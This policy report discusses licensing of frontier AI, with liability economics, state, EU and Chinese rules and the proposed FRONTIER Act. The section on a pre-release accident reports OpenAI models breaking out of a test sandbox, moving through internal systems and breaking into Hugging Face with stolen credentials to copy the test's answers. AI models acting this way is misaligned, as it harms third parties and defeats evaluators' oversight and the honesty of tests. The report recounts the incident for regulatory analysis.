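# Licensing High-Stakes AI Development Before Wide Deployment: Regulators, Evaluators and Engineers

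## What would be licensed, and what makes a regime accountable?

AI licensing is a proposal to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to get government permission before they train, use or release them. The licensing authority can attach conditions to a license, suspend it or revoke it. These licenses are different from software licenses, which are contracts that let customers run a program. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks, and supporters want similar treatment for the few companies whose AI systems might one day help cause mass death or very large damage.

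### The systems in question

Most proposals target frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable yet built. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines them by potential danger as well as capability. Its definition covers highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. The word "could" is deliberate, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and many of the paper's precautions would be taken before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities.

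The same paper concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. Laws usually use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a fixed compute threshold may miss models that a regulator would want to see.

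Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. A new model starts with random weights and no abilities, and acquires its abilities by processing enormous quantities of data on thousands of specialized chips (Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). The finished weights amount to a single computer file. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a certification scheme for frontier models based on the one for aircraft, anyone who obtains that file is in much the same position as the company that trained the model, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Other developers publish their weights on purpose, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. If an agency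 revoked the license of such a model, it could stop the developer from distributing it further, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it measures severe risks and what it does when they reach set levels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A company can rewrite its own framework, but a license could make the commitments binding.

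### From the 2023 hearings to 2026

Congress heard proposals to license AI within months of ChatGPT's release. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license and audit AI models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, backed a new agency at the same hearing. Jason Matheny, who headed the research institute RAND, also testified that year and called for "a licensing regime, a governance system of guardrails around the models". He was largely concerned with security. He wanted the government to be able to say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", and to demand security guarantees before models were deployed. The public seemed receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022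 poll in which 52 percent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey in which 70 percent did.

That September the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for AI legislation (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts: a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies would have needed a license for "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and for AI in high-risk situations. To get one, they would have had to supply information about their models, submit to the oversight body's audits, and run programs for risk management,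 data governance, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Congress did not enact the framework.

When Altman, the OpenAI chief, testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he had changed emphasis, asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Licensing returned to the debate in 2026, after AI companies had built models with strong hacking abilities. However, the executive order of that June set up only voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper notes that the order also expressly ruled out being read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

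### A license and its neighbors

People often use "licensing" loosely for any strict rule about AI. Six instruments come up repeatedly, and they differ in who must do what and when.

| Instrument | What it requires | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| License | An authority must give permission before the activity begins | A vaccine maker sends its studies and draft label to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may not sell until the agency agrees |
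| Registration | A firm tells the authorities who it is and what it does, and needs no approval | A bandage maker lists itself and its products with the FDA, then sells them |
| Disclosure | A firm gives information to the public | A cereal company prints the sugar content on the box |
| Audit | An examiner checks records or products against a standard | An outside accounting firm goes through a listed company's books every year |
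| Voluntary certification | Nothing; a firm may seek a seal of approval if it wants one | A coffee seller pays for a fair-trade mark, or sells without it |
| Liability after harm | A firm pays for damage it has caused | A manufacturer compensates a customer who fell from its faulty ladder |

Guha and colleagues define licensing regimes as ones that authorize an activity the law otherwise prohibits. A company that needs a license has to wait for the authorities to decide, while one that has registered, or that faces only liability, can go ahead in the meantime. If the agency is understaffed, licensing delays safe products, whereas registration or liability lets dangerous ones through. Legislatures can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the agency's decision. According to *Certified Safe*, the US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a new drug, and Congress extended the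 period to 180 days in 1962.

A regulation's official name is a poor guide to how it works. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each one before deciding whether to register it, so registration works as a license. A disclosure rule can have a similar effect if compliance is so expensive that only a few firms can afford it.

A legislature can take a middle course between the voluntary seal and the license by making safety standards compulsory and giving a supervisory authority power to punish breaches, without requiring firms to ask permission first. The authority might publish the offender's name, impose a fine or, in a bad case, shut the firm out of the market. Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as the step beyond this. They would reserve it for activities where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and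 other approaches look inadequate, and they thought in 2023 that imposing it on the systems of the day could be excessive. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the Guha article, estimates that creating a dedicated agency and clear criteria for licensing would take months, if not years.

### Company, model, evaluator, engineer

A company license depends on a judgment about the organization's security, management and record. Banks hold this kind of license, and a single one covers everything a bank is authorized to do. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed an operating license for "dominant" technology platforms, including those offering generative AI. Dominance would have depended on monthly users and annual sales, and top executives would have certified each year that their company complied. Guha and colleagues object that market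 size is the wrong test, since OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

When a license covers a model, the regulator judges the product. *Certified Safe* uses the term approval regulation for a regime in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft this way. The manufacturer and the agency agree on ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer may produce and sell the design once the agency has verified the results. This approach suits AI models less well. A crash test imitates a known kind of accident, but nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change a model's behavior enough to cast doubt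 on the earlier approval.

The two kinds can overlap. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the company would have held the license but would have had to supply information about particular models to get it.

An evaluator is a person or body that tests a model or checks a developer's precautions. Under some proposals, a government would license private bodies, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The license is meant to protect the evaluator's judgment from the influence of the developer that pays for the test. Financial auditors face a similar problem. By convention, an auditor counts as independent only if it earns nothing from the client apart from the audit fee. A stricter standard would forbid any payment from the client, as with public inspectors. In the United States, a separate body, the Public Company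 Accounting Oversight Board, also sets standards for the auditors of listed companies.

Professional licensing legally restricts certain work to people who meet set standards of training and conduct. Lawyers, for example, must pass an exam and a character check, and in many places they must keep studying afterwards. Several organizations have called for professional standards or licenses in data science and machine learning. An engineer who could lose a license has a personal reason to refuse when an employer wants to skip a test. A company license gives that reason only to the employer, which may be trying to release the system quickly.

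### Training, internal use, release

Lawmakers must decide at what point a license is needed, whoever holds it. Requiring one at release is closest to existing practice, since drug companies must also show that a product has passed its tests before they can sell it. But a release license doesn't cover anything that happens earlier. If a developer trained a model in a badly secured data center, a foreign state could steal the weights before the developer applied for release. Both Smith and Anderljung et al. therefore argue that release may be too late as the only checkpoint. A training license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

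Use inside the company falls between development and wide deployment, and is easy to overlook. Developers commonly use a new model internally, or have paid testers try it, well before releasing it to the public. Some models may never be sold, since a company might instead use one to develop intellectual property and sell that. A rule that covers only "wide deployment" would not apply to such a model, however capable. Enforcement is also harder, because a regulator can see a public launch but cannot easily see what runs on a company's own servers. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, with internal use as its example, among the five major challenges for its scheme.

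Governments rarely require permission before a product exists, but there are precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors, even if they only do research.

Some proposals would start licensing earlier, with the hardware. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for AI regulation called for licensing the data centers that host large models as well as the models. Smith illustrates the full sequence using Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership at the time. Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A legislature could combine these into one license, granted before development begins and kept only while the holder meets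 conditions at each later stage. Or it could require a license only for release and refuse it to any model whose developer had trained it carelessly. This last design would save the agency much work, but it would punish poor security only after the damage may have happened.

### Accountability in both directions

A licensing regime is accountable when each side has to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Companies, engineers and evaluators answer to the agency, which must be able to demand records, inspect premises, order audits and require prompt reports of serious accidents. If revocation is its only sanction, the agency may never dare to use it on a firm with hundreds of millions of customers, so it also needs lesser sanctions such as fines, new conditions and temporary suspension. Some sanctions can apply to individuals. For example, the US Securities and Exchange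 Commission can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company.

The agency itself must be accountable, since it can stop a business from operating. Courts can ask whether it followed the law and had evidence for its decision. The legislature writes its mandate, controls its budget and can question its head. The public can hold it to account only if people can find out what it decided and why. Existing agencies vary widely in how open they are. US authorities grant licenses for sensitive exports case by case, with wide discretion, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets members of the public comment on reactor licenses and take part in hearings. Guha and colleagues call this openness rare. An AI agency could not copy the reactor licensing process unchanged, because an application might contain details that would help someone steal or misuse the system.

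Both kinds of accountability suffer when the agency knows much less than the companies and so depends on them to understand the technology. Anderljung and colleagues warn that this dependence raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the interests of those it regulates. Their suggested defenses include independent experts and a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they supervised.

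*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", with a specific rule that names the test a developer must run. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, and a court can more readily check the refusal of a licence against them, but they go out of date quickly. The paper therefore recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving toward rules as knowledge improves. It also assumes that regulators begin with limited expertise. The agency would therefore have the most discretion when it understood the technology least, so the courts and the legislature would need to watch it from the start.

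## Why require permission before release?

Most firms can sell a new product without the government's permission. If it hurts someone, the victim can sue, and the risk of paying damages gives the firm a reason to be careful. Supporters of licensing argue that this arrangement would fail for the most powerful AI models, for five reasons. An accident could cost more than the developer can pay. People outside the company cannot judge whether a model is safe. Competition rewards whoever releases first. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Millions of people use the same model, so one defect reaches all of them at once. These reasons are not equally strong, and one of them can also be used to argue against licensing.

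### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, which the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. The paper names four factors that should decide between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually understand their own activities better than officials do, which favors liability. The chance that they cannot pay, or that nobody will sue them, favors regulation.

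A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability the same as one that would bring $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 (Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986). For a company, let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and L the loss if one happens. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, minimizes x + p(x)y instead, so it spends too little on care. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care.

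The gap between a developer's losses and society's can be large. In an invented example, a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $200 million precaution would halve that chance and cut expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss only from $50 million to $25 million. It skips the precaution because the $25 million saving is less than the $200 million cost.

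The example assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, the precaution would then save the developer the whole $50 million of expected payments, but that is still only a quarter of its cost. The developer would have to be worth $200 billion under negligence, or $400 billion under strict liability, before the precaution saved as much as it cost.

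The same gap also distorts the decision whether to release the model. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because most of those losses would fall on other people.

This premise is weaker for the richest companies. A developer worth more than $1 trillion would bear the whole loss in the example, so it would buy the precaution without being told to. Several of the companies building frontier models, or their parents, are far richer than the invented firm. The premise is strongest for smaller developers and for harms, such as mass death, that no payment can compensate for.

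The law could instead strengthen liability by requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) examines as a remedy for firms that could not pay for the harm they might do. In the example, a minimum of $400 billion would be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile, but very few companies in the world could meet it. Compulsory insurance looks more practical. Full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $1 billion, or $500 million if it took the precaution, so the discount would more than pay for the precaution. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because 95 percent of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

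Insurance only works this way if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Shavell found that insurance encourages care where precautions are easy to verify, such as installing a safety device, but can weaken it where they are hard to verify, such as how well a nuclear operator trains its staff. Much of a developer's safety work is hard to verify, including how thoroughly employees test a model and how closely they monitor it. The insurer would also need $1 trillion to pay the claim. Car insurers can expect few of their customers to crash at the same time, but a single defect in a widely used model could produce all of an insurer's claims at once. An insurer that inspected developers and refused to cover careless ones would be doing much of a licensing agency's work, and if insurance were compulsory, refusing it would have the same effect as denying a license.

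In May 2026, the White House was reportedly considering mandatory review of new models. Daniel Lyons argued for relying on the courts in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published that month by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He argued that lawsuits would show, case by case, which capabilities and design choices cause real injury, and that industry standards could then develop from experience. Lawsuits are a good way to learn about frequent, small harms, but they reveal little about a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe, because the first informative case might be the catastrophe itself.

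In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that society generally does best to use regulation and liability together, because regulators lack perfect information and firms may escape paying damages. On this view, a license would set a minimum level of care, and the threat of damages would encourage developers to address dangers the agency had not foreseen.

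### Can a regulator judge what customers cannot?

Customers have no practical way to tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and neither do the people who live near the power station. The developer may not know either, which is the first reason Anderljung and colleagues give for regulating frontier models.

But a regulator is also an outsider, and Lyons bases his main objection on this. A drug has fixed chemical properties, so its risks are bounded and measurable, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs. Lyons calls this uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers because nobody has a full list of them. Even developers with complete access to their own models can't prevent fabricated answers. If the developers can't predict such failures, Lyons argues, a government certificate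 would offer "at most a false sense of security".

The objection is persuasive against a certificate declaring a model safe in general, but less so against tests for particular dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit software flaws. Some people dismissed the announcement as publicity. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran its own tests. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that the institute found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take human experts 20 hours.

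Outsiders with access to a model can establish that it has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it has none, since another tester might find what they missed. An agency therefore has firmer grounds for refusing a license, or attaching conditions to it, than for promising the public that a licensed model is harmless. It can also set conditions that do not require predicting the model's behavior, such as rules on how the company guards the weights. All this assumes that the agency can hire competent people. Tech Policy Press warns that real enforcement will be lacking if the only experts able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies.

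### Speed, recall and reach

A developer that spends money and several weeks on precautions may lose customers to a rival that does not. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. This is a familiar argument for any safety regulation, and it doesn't by itself show that the rule has to be a license.

Lyons replies that developers have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves, and cites Mythos as proof. Anthropic found the problem and withheld the model, though no law required it to, and gave access to a small group of organizations, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defenses. The case shows that competitive pressure does not always lead a developer to release a model. But it was one company's decision about one model, and a binding rule is meant to cover developers that would decide differently.

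Only some models can be recalled after release. Published or stolen weights cannot be recalled, so any check on them has to happen before they get out. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, and a government could rely partly on ordering its withdrawal after release. But such an order would not undo harm that had already happened, such as the theft of medical records or the release of a pathogen.

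Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers offer the same model through chatbots and programming interfaces, and that other firms build it into their own products, possibly in safety-critical sectors. One flaw can therefore appear in hospitals and banks on the same day. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, one repair reaches all of them just as quickly. A developer can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and look for defects while few people are exposed. Regulators could require staged release through an ordinary safety rule as well as through a license.

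### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson from Mythos. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why the company had until then asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 it expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. A law written at that stage could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

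The opposite danger, which Amodei calls the Collingridge dilemma, was that the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Transparency was meant to deal with both problems. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower, better rules. Anthropic supported state transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026.

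By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Mythos had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and the essay argues that biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI shortly after. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time a model can go "from an amusing toy" to something far more powerful. Amodei now wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block or reverse a release in four areas of risk. Anthropic published a detailed legislative proposal alongside the essay.

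This reasoning was strongest for hacking, where outside testers had confirmed the danger. For biological weapons and loss of control, it still rested on a forecast, so Hayek's objection kept more of its force there. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Such suspicions are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it, since the British test results, for example, did not depend on Anthropic's motives.

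### An accident before release

Amodei's proposal concentrated on release. Within weeks, an accident showed what a rule of that kind can miss.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not say whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in.

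OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and of a more capable model that was not. To measure the most the models could do, it made them less likely to refuse and ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the models could install software through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and copied the answers from its production database.

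The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to OpenAI's later technical report, cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had gained complete control of at least one server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads.

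A rule that applied only at release would have missed most of this. OpenAI said the more capable model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release, so the company would not have submitted it for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone through a release check, but the version that customers use has filters that the tested version lacked. The accident also happened during an evaluation of dangerous abilities, which a release rule might require. A regulator that orders such tests must therefore consider how companies contain the tests.

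The incident also illustrates Shavell's point about firms that escape being sued. Hugging Face's first announcement didn't say who was responsible, and the public found out because OpenAI disclosed it. In the invented example, if victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to the developer, the developer's expected saving from the precaution would fall from $25 million to $12.5 million. It is also unclear whether any law required OpenAI to come forward. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the reporting laws of three US states arguably did not cover the event, mainly because they apply to incidents involving injury, death or enormous damage, or to a narrow class of deceptive model behavior.

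The evidence for Lyons's claim that companies police themselves is mixed. OpenAI disclosed the incident, shut down the prototype and accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra. But several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI also conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

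Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who heads CSET, argues that governments should look inside AI companies, as they already do with laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. A first step would be to run today's pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model a company has. Arnold and Llerena also favor regular reports on unreleased models. They cite the evaluation group METR, which argues that tying assessments to a launch date encourages companies to rush them.

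A license covering internal use might not have prevented the break-in, because no inspector could have known about a software flaw that nobody had yet found. But it could have required OpenAI to monitor its tests closely, stop them at the first warning sign, and tell the authorities promptly if a model got out.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring permission delays good products as well as bad ones. In the invented example, the precaution leaves society $300 million better off after its cost. If the public loses $10 million in benefits for each day it goes without the model, a 30-day wait while an agency confirms that the developer has taken the precaution would cancel that gain. If the model could cause no more than $100 billion of harm, the precaution would not be worth its $200 million cost even without a delay.

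Lyons stresses the loss of experimentation and competition, and adds that compliance costs burden start-ups more than established firms. Licensing can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that security teams need models with strong hacking skills to find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face detected and analyzed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. An agency that held back a model with these skills would keep it from defenders as well as criminals, unless it let trusted defenders use it first.

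Amodei agrees that regulation can be too slow in other fields. He complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he asks for faster approval of medicines developed with AI. He would check AI models strictly and loosen the checks on what people make with them.

These costs support the position of Anderljung and colleagues, who would license only the highest-risk activities, and only if lighter measures look inadequate. In 2023 they wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. The tests of Mythos suggest that some models now do, at least for hacking. Ordinary liability, a lighter measure, may be enough when a wealthy company causes a modest harm that victims can trace, which describes most uses of AI. The case for a license is much stronger when a developer is working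 on a model that could do more damage than the developer could pay for, even if it never intends to sell the model.

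## Which laws and bills come close to a license?

As of December 2026, no AI statute in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely mainly on developers publishing their safety plans. The EU can order a model off the market after its release. China comes closest to licensing, because a company there needs official clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. The main bill in the US Congress would require large developers to register.

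### Three state laws

California's S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, also lists duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protections for employee whistleblowers. A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in danger.

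No state official has to approve the framework, so a company could publish a weak one, follow it and break no rule. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the state attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company ignores its own promises, whereas before the company risked little more than bad publicity.

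Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to the California law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office saying who they are and who owns them, which is a form of registration.

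Illinois went further in 2026 with S.B. 315, which requires developers to use an outside evaluator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, describes how two other states dropped that requirement. New York's legislators included it in the first version of RAISE and removed it after fierce opposition. California's added it to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now only require developers to say whether they used an outside evaluator. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a shutdown requirement.

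CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirror what companies already do became law. This helps explain why none of the three laws resembles a license. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would make the state rules something like a national standard.

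### Europe can stop a model after release

The EU AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the California threshold. The European Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. CSIS points out that the European rules cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law.

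These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

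A provider does not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission has to notice a problem and act on it, and it may do so too late if the model is open-weight.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had hacked other organizations during tests. But the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. That argument seems weaker for a model that was already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the Commission fully accepted the argument, its new powers would not cover the kind of accident that prompted the investigations.

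The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. The company also has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be partly to blame. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in that exposes data may not cause any of these.

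### China's clearance before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not to models they only study or use internally. If a service could influence public opinion, as practically any chatbot could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

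Although the process is called "filing", in practice the provider needs permission, because officials test the service themselves and can delay its launch until they are satisfied. The regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the fault, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. Fines come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

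The tests are mostly about content. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should keep at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable. The standard's 31 risks begin with content that violates "core socialist values" and include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China's rules show that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval, but they provide little evidence about whether an agency could judge catastrophic risk.

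The table arranges the five regimes roughly from disclosure to permission.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Does anyone have to approve the model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies | As in California, plus a statement of identity and ownership | No |
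| Illinois S.B. 315 | Frontier developers | Similar duties, plus outside evaluation | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission names | Notify the Commission; test; reduce systemic risks; report incidents | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Assess security; file the algorithm | Yes, in practice |

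### Published, followed or adequate?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sees a gap in these laws and bills. Shortly before ARI published its own plan for federal regulation on August 6, 2026, its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserted that no existing law and "no proposal on offer" required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. A company might have to publish its practices and follow them, but nobody could penalize it if those practices were inadequate. ARI argues that this gap has already done harm, because each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, with no outside standard to prevent it.

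The claim is right about California and New York. An outside evaluation like the one Illinois requires narrows the gap only if the evaluator judges whether the plan is good. An auditor who checks only compliance can truthfully report that a company has followed a poor plan.

The claim is too broad if it covers all laws. The EU AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model. Providers must achieve these results, and the Commission can fine those that fall short. However, the Act sets no limit on acceptable risk. Under its code of practice, the company first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission can disagree afterwards. The standard of adequacy will therefore stay vague until the Commission or a court applies it to a case. China's tests have a pass mark, but they mostly cover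 a different kind of risk.

ARI's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have developers publish frameworks that meet federal standards and submit to government examination. Officials would then need to know what adequate safety looks like, so the argument Amodei took from Hayek applies. If they chose the wrong standard, every developer would have to meet it.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

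The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's rules on frameworks "closely track the state laws", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

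The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It groups developers into tiers by their size over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

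| Tier | Size over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; commission a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register |
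| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Have a licensed assessor judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a large developer's auditor only certifies that the company follows its own framework, while a very large developer's assessor must also judge how good the company's safety practices are.

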